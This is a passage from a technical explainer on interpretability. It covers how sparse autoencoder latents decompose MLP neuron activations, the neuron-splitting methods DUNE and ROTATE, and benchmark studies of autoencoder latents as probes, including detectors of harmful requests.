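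### The arithmetic

Suppose an autoencoder describes the MLP input $x$. Latent $j$ has activation $c_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, the decoder bias is $b_d$, and $e$ is the reconstruction error:

$$x = b_d + \sum_j c_j d_j + e$$

The two sides are exactly equal, because $e$ is by definition whatever the rest leaves out. Neuron $i$ computes its pre-activation as $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of $W_{\text{in}}$. The dot product of $w_i$ with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

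$$z_i = \sum_j c_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) + (w_i \cdot b_d + b_i) + w_i \cdot e$$

The first term sums the latents' contributions, each of which is the latent's activation times a coefficient, $w_i \cdot d_j$. The coefficient depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every token. An active latent raises the neuron's pre-activation if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so a dictionary of 16,000 latents may produce only a few dozen nonzero contributions.

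The second term is a constant that sets the neuron's effective threshold. This constant can differ a lot from the neuron's own bias. For example, if the bias is −0.2 and the decoder bias contributes −1.0, the latents have to contribute more than 1.2 before a ReLU neuron activates.

The third term is the reconstruction error's contribution, a single number on each token.

This equation holds for any dictionary, even a random one, though the error would be larger. The equation is therefore not evidence that the latents match the model's features. A different dictionary would give a different list of contributions to the same pre-activation.

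Many public autoencoders describe the residual stream $h$ before normalisation, which adds a complication. The fixed part of the normalisation can be folded into the neuron's weights, giving $\tilde{w}_i$, and what remains is division by a number $s$ that depends on the token:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_j c_j\,(\tilde{w}_i \cdot d_j) + \tilde{w}_i \cdot b_d + \tilde{w}_i \cdot e\right] + b_i$$

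Dividing by $s$ scales all the contributions equally but leaves the neuron's bias unchanged. A feature with a coefficient of zero can therefore still affect the neuron, because a strong feature lengthens the residual stream vector and so shrinks every other contribution.

The autoencoder also has to describe the residual stream at the point where it enters the MLP. In a standard transformer layer, an autoencoder trained on the stream at the end of the previous layer misses what the attention block adds before the MLP.

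### A neuron for "Eiffel Tower" and "prime factors"

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a constant of −1.2 and four latents that affect it. When active, "Eiffel" contributes 0.9, "Tower" 0.8, "prime" 1.0 and "factors" 0.7. For now, we assume the error contributes nothing.

| Active latents | Total contribution | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Tower | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
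| prime | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| factors | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Eiffel, Tower | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| prime, factors | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eiffel, prime | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each phrase activates the neuron at 0.5, but no single word activates it. The neuron is polysemantic, since a Paris landmark and a topic in arithmetic are unrelated, but its input coefficients explain why it responds to both. Its activation alone doesn't distinguish the phrases, so later layers have to combine it with other neurons, as in the "social security" example.

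The last row is a false alarm. "Eiffel" with "prime" activates the neuron more strongly than either real phrase does. This is harmless only if the two latents are never active together, which depends on what they represent. If each represents the previous token, they can't both be active at the same position. If they represent words anywhere in the last few sentences, an article on the mathematics of the Eiffel Tower could activate both.

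Suppose the whole −1.2 is the neuron's own bias, and an unrelated feature makes the residual stream 1.5 times as long. On "Eiffel Tower", the total contribution falls from 1.7 to 1.13, below the threshold of 1.2, so the neuron is inactive even though both words are present.

The reconstruction error can do the same. If it contributes −0.6 on some occurrence of "Eiffel Tower", the pre-activation is 1.7 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the true activation is 0, while the latents alone predict 0.5. With an error of +0.6, "prime" would activate the neuron by itself, at 0.4.

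Even an error nearly orthogonal to the neuron's weights can change whether the neuron is active. If the weight vector $w_i$ has length 1 and the error $e$ has length 6, a cosine similarity of −0.1 gives $w_i \cdot e = -0.6$. The dictionary's overall reconstruction score doesn't measure this effect. A better check is to compute $w_i \cdot e$ on many tokens and count how often it changes whether the neuron is active.

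### What the coefficients leave out

Ranking the latents by coefficient and reading the neuron's meaning from the top of the list can mislead in several ways.

The nonlinearity sets the neuron's output to zero for every combination of latents that stays below the threshold. In the example, "prime" has the largest coefficient, but the neuron stays at zero on a text about prime ministers that activates no other relevant latent. A large coefficient means that a latent could help activate the neuron, but whether it does depends on the other active latents.

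Contributions to the pre-activation also don't carry over to the activation. On "Eiffel Tower", removing either latent lowers the activation from 0.5 to 0. Each latent therefore seems to contribute 0.5, for a total of 1.0, which is twice the actual activation. Both latents must be present for the neuron to activate, so no way of dividing the 0.5 between them is obviously right.

The weights also don't show which latents belong together, so that information has to come from the text. The four coefficients are all large and positive, and nothing in them pairs "Eiffel" with "Tower" rather than with "prime".

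Some large coefficients may be coincidental. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the largest cosine similarity with a given neuron's weights would be around 0.08, about four times the typical value. A latent with a similarity of 0.08 could therefore rank near the top of the list by chance, particularly if it is never active at the same time as the others.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, states the underlying problem for a whole layer. Leaving out biases, he writes the activations as

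$$\sigma(Wx) = m(x) \odot Wx, \qquad m(x)_i = \frac{\sigma(Wx)_i}{(Wx)_i}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a ReLU, each entry of $m(x)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Everything apart from $m(x)$ is linear, so a simple account of $m(x)$ in terms of the input features would explain how the layer builds its output features. But in general the only way to find $m(x)$ is to apply the nonlinearity and see which neurons are active, which is the step that needed explaining. Sharkey therefore calls feature construction in standard MLPs "non-decomposable".

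That view seems too pessimistic about a single neuron. Twenty latents that are each on or off have about a million combinations, but "add up the contributions and check whether they exceed 1.2" is a short and complete rule that covers all of them. The view fits a whole layer much better, because an output feature may depend on which of several thousand neurons are active.

### Gated neurons

The MLP layer that Sharkey recommends instead, the bilinear layer, multiplies two projections of the input and applies no nonlinearity to either:

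$$a_i = (g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is just the first projection, a linear function of the input. If we substitute the latents and leave out the constants and the error,

$$a_i = \sum_j \sum_k c_j c_k\,(g_i \cdot d_j)(u_i \cdot d_k)$$

so the activation is a sum over pairs of latents. Sharkey stores the equivalent coefficients for the input's coordinates in a three-dimensional array, with entries $B_{ijk} = W_{1(ij)}W_{2(ik)}$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two weight matrices. The array is fixed by the weights and describes the layer on every possible input.

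A bilinear neuron can detect both phrases without a threshold. Let "Eiffel" and "prime" each contribute 1 to the first projection and nothing to the second, and let "Tower" and "factors" each contribute 0.5 to the second and nothing to the first. "Eiffel Tower" gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does "prime factors". Any single word gives 0, and "Eiffel" with "prime" gives 2 × 0 = 0. This removes the false alarm in the table, but "Eiffel factors" would still give 0.5, so the neuron remains polysemantic.

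The drawback of bilinear neurons is the number of terms. With 50 active latents, an ordinary neuron's pre-activation has 50 contributions, while a bilinear neuron's activation has 2,500 products, or 1,275 terms after adding together the two products for each pair of different latents.

Errors are also harder to separate, because the error in each projection multiplies everything in the other and is no longer a separate term. Suppose the latents give 2 for one projection and 1 for the other, and the error adds −0.5 to each. The latents alone predict an activation of 2 × 1 = 2, but the true activation is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

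Sharkey hopes that understanding pairs could replace listing every feature. If the number of features a model can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, nobody could list them all, but it might be possible to understand how the layer constructs them from a smaller set. He presents this as speculative. He also notes that in Shazeer's tests on models with about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. He knew of no tests at larger scale.

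The analysis carries over to the gated neurons in current models with one change. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is the bilinear activation times $1/(1+e^{-g_i \cdot x})$, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 0.95 when the gate projection $g_i \cdot x$ is 3, 0.73 when it is 1 and 0.05 when it is −3. The sum over pairs is therefore a good approximation when the gate projection is strongly positive. When it is closer to zero, the factor matters, and it depends on all the active latents at once.

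### Splitting a unit by what drives it

Since the weights don't show which inputs belong together, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, group them by using activations. DUNE stands for "disentangling units with no error". It replaces one unit with several subunits that always add up to the original, and it doesn't need an autoencoder or any labels. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large dataset and keep the examples on which the unit is most active. In the language-model experiments, this meant 100,000 tokens per unit.
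2. For each example, multiply the unit's incoming weights by the activations they act on. This gives a vector of contributions, one for each unit in the layer before. Rescale it to length 1, so that only the pattern matters.
3. Cluster these vectors with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves ambiguous examples out. Each cluster becomes a subunit, represented by the weighted average of its vectors.
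4. Divide the unit's incoming weights among the subunits. If an input matters clearly more to one group of subunits than to the rest, that group shares its weight equally. Otherwise all the subunits share it. DUNE sets the margin for "clearly more" separately for each unit, by trying 20 values and keeping the one that best separates the clusters.

For simplicity, suppose the four words in the example are separate units in the previous layer. The strongest examples form two clusters, one driven by "Eiffel" and "Tower" and the other by "prime" and "factors", so each subunit gets two of the four weights. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to the average share of the weights, so each subunit gets −0.6. On "Eiffel Tower", the first subunit is at 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.1 and the second is at −0.6, for a total of 0.5, as before.

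Because the rewriting loses nothing, it also keeps the false alarm. When "Eiffel" appears with "prime", the subunits are at 0.3 and 0.4, which still total 0.7. The first subunit is also at 0.3 on "Eiffel" alone, where the original neuron is inactive. DUNE shows which inputs belong together, but its subunits are weakly positive or negative on most text, whereas an autoencoder's latents are mostly zero.

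In the language models, Bağcı and colleagues split the coordinates of the MLP output, $W_{\text{out}}a$, and not the MLP's neurons, despite the method's name. The inputs to each coordinate are the hidden neurons, so a subunit is a group of hidden neurons that tend to write to that coordinate together. Because the MLP output has no privileged basis, a feature may appear in many coordinates, with a separate subunit for it in each. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy.

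Splitting the hidden neurons would be harder because their inputs are the coordinates of the MLP input, and dividing the weights by coordinate could split the direction of a single feature. Clustering the contributions of autoencoder latents, $c_j(w_i \cdot d_j)$, would avoid this but would reintroduce the reconstruction error.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on two layers of Gemma 3 270M and one of Qwen3 0.6B. In layer 16 of Gemma, DUNE turned 640 coordinates into about 16,400 subunits. The table compares these subunits with a BatchTopK autoencoder of similar size. Higher values are better in every row.

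| Test | Original coordinates | DUNE subunits | BatchTopK latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Predicting activation strength | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Finding the odd passage out | 20.3 | 20.8 | 27.8 |
| Separating active from inactive text by embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 83.0 |
| Variance explained (%) | 100 | 100 | 94.3 |

In the third test, a language model is given four passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Neither the coordinates nor the subunits do noticeably better than the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the standard test counts even weak activations. When Bağcı and colleagues counted a unit as active only above 75% of its maximum, the subunits scored 38.3, against 42.6 for the BatchTopK latents. On the first test, with a threshold of 25%, the subunits scored 85.5 and beat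 every other method. The subunits thus seem coherent when strongly active but not very specific otherwise.

The results on the other two layers were mixed. In Qwen, the subunits did slightly worse on the embedding test than the original coordinates, though both did better than the autoencoders. The reconstruction was exact in every case, which follows from the arithmetic.

The examples are still suggestive. Coordinate 139 in the same Gemma layer had the automatic description "text describing software development and troubleshooting", but it was also active on conversational prose. DUNE split it into 24 subunits. The evaluation sampled eight of them, including one for the Middle East, one for font styles in web code, one for dates in system logs and one for consecutive items.

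The evidence is stronger for vision, the main subject of the paper. Splitting the units in the last layer of the image model DINOv2 into eight times as many subunits raised the similarity of the images that most activate a unit from 36.2 to 64.9. The best autoencoder reached 56.9. Splitting the weights at random gave 35.7, so the improvement came from the clustering, not from having more units.

Bağcı and colleagues also removed objects from a model's image captions by changing the units that supported a "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?". They scored each method by multiplying the share of target objects removed by the share of other objects kept. DUNE's best setting removed 69% of the target objects and kept 56% of the others, for a score of 38.9. The best autoencoder scored 31.9, and the original units scored 22.9.

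DUNE can only find concepts that occur in its dataset and strongly activate the unit. It is also slow, taking 26–30 hours on one A100 graphics card for a single DINOv2 layer, though Bağcı and colleagues hadn't optimised the code. Repeated runs on the same data gave similar subunits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

Some methods separate a neuron's meanings without producing parts that a researcher can edit. PURE, an earlier method for vision models, also clusters the circuits behind a unit's activations but does not split the unit. NeuronScope, a method for language models, separates only the descriptions of a neuron.

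### Splitting a neuron by the vocabulary

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split hidden neurons into parts without running the model on any text. Their method, ROTATE, starts from the vocabulary projection $wU$ of a neuron's weight vector $w$, where $U$ is the model's output matrix. If the neuron represents a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores in this projection and the rest should be near zero.

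Kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape:

$$\text{Kurt} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\ell$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a direction raises 0.1% of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the other tokens at zero, its kurtosis is about 995. If it raises five separate groups of that size, the kurtosis falls to about 195. Mixing concepts together therefore lowers the kurtosis, and ROTATE looks for nearby directions that raise it.

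To check that kurtosis tracks monosemanticity, Avrahamy and colleagues used neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had identified as representing single concepts. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo. The comparison is a little circular, because these neurons stand out partly for the clear patterns in their vocabulary projections. But ablating them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about their concepts, which is independent evidence.

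ROTATE searches for a direction $v$, called a vocabulary channel, that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\right) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards kurtosis, and the second keeps $v$ close to the neuron's weights $w$. ROTATE produces $v$ by reflecting $w$, which preserves its length. A reflection can map $w$ to any other vector of the same length, so the search effectively covers every direction. Repeating the search would mostly find the same channel again, so ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores before looking for the next channel. It does this 50 times for each weight vector.

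Unlike DUNE's subunits, the channels don't add up exactly to the original weight vector. With the best settings found in a parameter search, they left 28% of the vector's length unexplained, and pairs of channels from the same neuron had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.22.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model describe each channel using its top 50 tokens and the texts that most activated it, so the descriptions required data. They then prompted a model to write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

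| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels that pass | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best autoencoder baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed. ROTATE still clearly beat the autoencoders, but this doesn't show that autoencoder latents are a poor way to rewrite a neuron. The baseline used the residual-stream latents whose encoder directions had the largest dot products with the neuron's weights, but a latent's contribution depends on its decoder direction and how active it is. For example, the baseline would rank a latent with a coefficient of 2 that never gets above 0.1 over one with a coefficient of 0.5 that often reaches 5, even though the first contributes at most 0.2 and the second often contributes 2.5.

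A second test measured how much of the neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For a text that strongly activated the neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues took the channel most aligned with the MLP input and asked a language model to pick that channel's description from five options. The model was right 49–60% of the time, compared with 36–49% for the autoencoders and 20% for guessing.

They also removed single channels from the weights. Removing the channel most aligned with an input $x$ reduced the neuron's activation on $x$ to nearly zero, while removing the channels assigned to other inputs hardly changed it. The first effect is partly due to how they chose the channel, since removing a channel $v$ changes the projection in proportion to $v \cdot x$. The small effect of removing the other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate.

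For 20 neurons in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where the top 50 tokens of each channel ranked in the neuron's own vocabulary projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle, where tokens chosen at random would also rank on average. The neuron's weights therefore don't single these tokens out. They take the result as a sign that the channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection misses, but it deserves more caution than they give it. The evidence for the channels has to come from the tests with real text.

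ROTATE's most useful result may be its unusually good explanation of a gated neuron, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma. The neuron's activation is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, and negative on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". The gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so either subject can open the gate. In the up vector, a channel for "negative" and "positive" aligns with the first kind of text, and another channel points away from the second kind. The up projection was 1.76 and the activation 2.76 in an example of the first kind, compared with −2.25 and −4.53 in an example of the second.

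The output weights fit this account. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". A negative activation reverses the sign of the neuron's output and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". So the neuron has two meanings, one for each sign, and a description that ignored the sign would conflate them.

Avrahamy and colleagues used the same idea to describe whole neurons in Llama, with one description for positive activations and one for negative. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained a given activation. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons against those from a strong method based on top-activating texts. On the very top activations, ROTATE nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined activating texts with the neuron's vocabulary projection. Methods that start from the most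 extreme examples describe those better than they describe moderate activations.

The method only looks for directions that line up with the vocabulary, so it would miss a neuron that tracks position in the text, or one that makes predictions less certain without favouring any particular token. It takes fairly little compute, needing 3.8 hours on one H100 graphics card for all 9,216 neurons in a Gemma layer. Different random seeds gave channels with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

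### What a latent reads and writes

The same arithmetic can describe a latent in terms of the weights around it. For an autoencoder trained on neuron activations, each latent's decoder direction $d_k$ has one entry per neuron. When the latent is active at strength $c_k$, its part of the reconstruction adds

$$c_k\,W_{\text{out}}\,d_k$$

to the residual stream. This is exact, because the MLP output is a linear function of the neurons' activations. Multiplying $W_{\text{out}}d_k$ by the model's output matrix then estimates which tokens the latent directly promotes, as for a single neuron.

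What the latent reads is less straightforward, since its encoder direction $r_k$ acts on neurons that have already passed through the nonlinearity. In a ReLU layer, the latent responds to the MLP input along

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_{k,i}\,w_i$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the encoder's weight on neuron $i$. This direction changes whenever a neuron becomes active or inactive. The weights therefore settle what a latent writes, while finding out what it reads requires knowing which neurons are active on the text in question. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script has substantial weights on 27 neurons, so a full account of its input would have to combine 27 lists of contributions, each with its own threshold.

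A researcher with one dictionary for the MLP input and another for the MLP output can connect their latents through the neurons. Let $v_i$ be the direction that neuron $i$ writes and $r_l$ the encoder direction of output latent $l$. Input latent $j$ then contributes

$$c_j \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (r_l \cdot v_i)(w_i \cdot d_j)$$

to the reading of latent $l$. If the "Eiffel Tower" neuron has $r_l \cdot v_i = 2$, then "Eiffel" contributes 1.8, "Tower" contributes 1.6 and the constant contributes −2.4. The total is 1.0, which is twice the neuron's activation of 0.5.

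The neuron is inactive when only "Eiffel" is present, so the connection disappears. This may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues found nothing meaningful when they passed one latent's direction at a time through an MLP. A neuron that needs two features to activate doesn't respond to either alone, so the test would miss it even if the dictionary were perfect. Including inactive neurons would avoid that problem, but it would also add connections through neurons that are never active on the relevant text. Transcoders avoid this choice because they don't describe the computation in terms of neurons.

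## Testing whether autoencoder latents make better probes

Researchers can run sparse probes on an autoencoder's latents just as they do on a model's neurons. Some do this to evaluate the autoencoder. If it has learned a feature such as "this is French", a single latent should predict that label well. Others want a working detector, for example of harmful requests, and hope that latents will make a better one than raw activations do. To succeed, their probe has to beat the best classifier that anyone could train on the same activations, even one that uses every coordinate.

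A detector made from one latent can't draw a boundary that an ordinary linear probe couldn't. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, the latent's activation depends only on $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its encoder direction, so a threshold on the activation is also a threshold on $w \cdot x$. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing less data. A dense linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights to fit, while choosing one latent out of 131,072 takes only 17 bits, so a single-latent probe should overfit less, provided that some latent matches the concept. (A probe on several latents can also represent some nonlinear boundaries, because each latent has its own threshold.)

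### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M for their benchmark suite, *SAEBench*. They probed the latents on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The researchers averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text.

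Probes on latents from every autoencoder clearly beat probes on the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This is a weak baseline because the residual stream has no privileged basis. SAEBench and the main studies of latents as detectors cover only residual-stream autoencoders, so they provide little direct evidence about whether latents would beat the MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues probed.

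Probe scores differed little between autoencoder designs. Matryoshka autoencoders did best in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, but ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents had the best single-latent scores overall. Either the designs isolate these concepts about equally well, or the test is too noisy to show the difference.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the test's noise by running it five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the scores from two single runs must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Chanin also checked a version of the test that SAEBench added later, which uses 113 datasets and sets the strength of L1 regularisation by cross-validation.

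| Test | Latents | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original, 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Newer, 113 datasets | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Newer, 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |

With one latent, the original test can easily miss a real difference. The frozen-decoder baseline of Korznikov and colleagues was 0.029 less accurate than their trained autoencoder, and a single run of the original test couldn't reliably detect a gap that small.

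A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Each had 4,096 latents, enough to learn roughly the most common quarter of the features. Chanin measured each autoencoder's quality by pairing its latents with the true features and averaging the cosine similarities. For features within the autoencoders' capacity, this quality had a rank correlation of 0.70 with single-latent probe accuracy. For rarer features, which the autoencoders shouldn't be tracking, the correlation was 0.01. This is good evidence that the test measures something real, at least on data that fits the theory. With 16 latents, however, detecting single features was too easy a task to rank autoencoders that were all fairly good. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

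On Gemma-2-2B, the newer test distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka autoencoders, but it showed only small differences among four variants of the Matryoshka design. With the original test and one latent, a different autoencoder scored best for each of three training seeds. Most researchers who propose a new design compare it with a similar one, so the differences they are looking for are close to the smallest that even the better test can detect.

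Comparing probes that use different numbers of latents can also reveal feature splitting. In SAEBench's test for absorption, Karvonen and colleagues probe for a word's first letter and count another latent as part of the feature only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. If one latent gives an F1 of 0.80, two give 0.90 and three give 0.91, they treat the feature as split across two latents.

### The quiver of arrows

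The largest test of latents as detectors is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and deliberately included hard ones. Some tasks are simple, such as identifying whether an athlete plays basketball. Others require judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another.

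They used public JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK autoencoders. They recorded Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, where the baselines did best, on the last token of each text. They selected 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. In preliminary tests, the dictionary's width hardly mattered, but autoencoders with more active latents gave better probes, so they used the least sparse autoencoder available at each of three widths.

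The baselines were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network, all using the raw activations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes as an additional option. They call their procedure the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow:

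1. Train all the baselines, choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, choose again on the validation data, and record the new choice's AUC on test data.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The result can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data.

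The simpler comparison of counting how often the SAE probe gets the higher test score rewards luck. If two methods both have a true AUC of 0.85 and their test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher score averages 0.861, so adding the second method would seem to help by about 0.01 even though it is no better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe making this mistake when SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. They couldn't reliably pick the winner in advance using the validation data.

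With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers weren't surprised, because a dense probe has enough data in these conditions and an autoencoder discards some information. They expected latents to help when data was scarce or unreliable.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result |
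|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | 128-latent SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
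| Covariate shift | 8 test sets unlike the training data | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data was no longer a guide to the test data. Under label noise, for example, the validation labels were wrong too.

In the harder conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so they had many chances to improve the results. Latents could still be better on some tasks despite an average gain of zero. But to benefit, a practitioner would have to recognise those tasks beforehand, and validation scores weren't good enough for that.

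### Generalising to new kinds of text

The failure under covariate shift is the most informative, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. In one of the eight tasks, the researchers trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was reasonable but left out the restriction to English.

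Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes did worse on shifted data because they included irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the relevant latents caused most of the loss.

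In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept: whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and autoencoders with 131,000 latents. They selected single latents using 2,000 examples from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, then tested those latents on similar questions, yes-or-no questions, equations with missing variables, and questions about celebrities and invented people.

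On SQuAD, the best latents in layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for dense linear probes. On the other datasets, neither method was consistently better. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on the questions most like SQuAD's, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. Both methods did well on equations, but the latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

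Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for three of the new datasets in layer 20, but these weren't the latents selected using SQuAD. They take this as a sign that the dictionary contains useful features that the usual search fails to find. That reading is fair, but it doesn't much help someone building a detector, because identifying those latents requires labelled examples from the new domain, which could also be used to train a new dense probe.

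The most practical test comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training examples and an out-of-distribution set of 3,850 examples from different sources. That set contained harmful requests disguised in ways not found in the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful.

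A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on validation data and above 0.999 on the new distribution. Single latents couldn't even fit the training data well. Probes with between 5 and 20 latents came close to the dense probe on familiar data, but were clearly worse on the new distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. As with neurons, selecting latents by mean difference and by L1 regularisation gave similar results.

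The autoencoders had seen no conversations written by the model, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data, but on the new distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with the retrained one. A drop of 0.048 means the probe ranks about 5% of positive and negative pairs in the wrong order, up from less than 0.1%.

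This last experiment helps to explain the result. If the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_j c_j d_j$, a linear probe $v$ on it computes

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot b_d + \sum_j c_j\,(v \cdot d_j)$$

which is a probe on every latent at once, with weights $v \cdot d_j$. The loss therefore can't be due to using too few latents. Some of the information that made the original probe generalise was evidently in the reconstruction error.

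Smith and colleagues list other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features. The latents may represent the components of harmful intent poorly, or they may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, in which case sparsity gives no reason to favour the real ones. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

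### Combining evidence from several tokens

A probe on the last token can miss information from earlier in the text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained SAE probes on each latent's maximum activation over all the tokens, and baseline probes on each raw coordinate's maximum. They reported in 2024 that the SAE probes slightly outperformed the baseline at detecting biology-related misuse.

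The baseline is weak because taking the maximum of each coordinate makes much less sense without a privileged basis. If one token has the activation $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$, the coordinate-wise maximum is $(1, 1)$, which may mean something different from either. A latent's maximum has a clearer meaning because it is the latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use. For activations $x_t$ it computes

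$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The direction $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines how that token's activation affects the prediction. The probe learns both from the labels.

On a random subset of their datasets, SAE probes on the last token beat the last-token baseline only 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum across tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the researchers added the stronger baseline and used validation data to choose between the last token and the whole text for both SAE probes and baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The subset had at most 60 datasets, so even the highest rate means about a dozen wins. Still, more than half of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens, which a dense probe can do too.

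### Finding faults in a dataset

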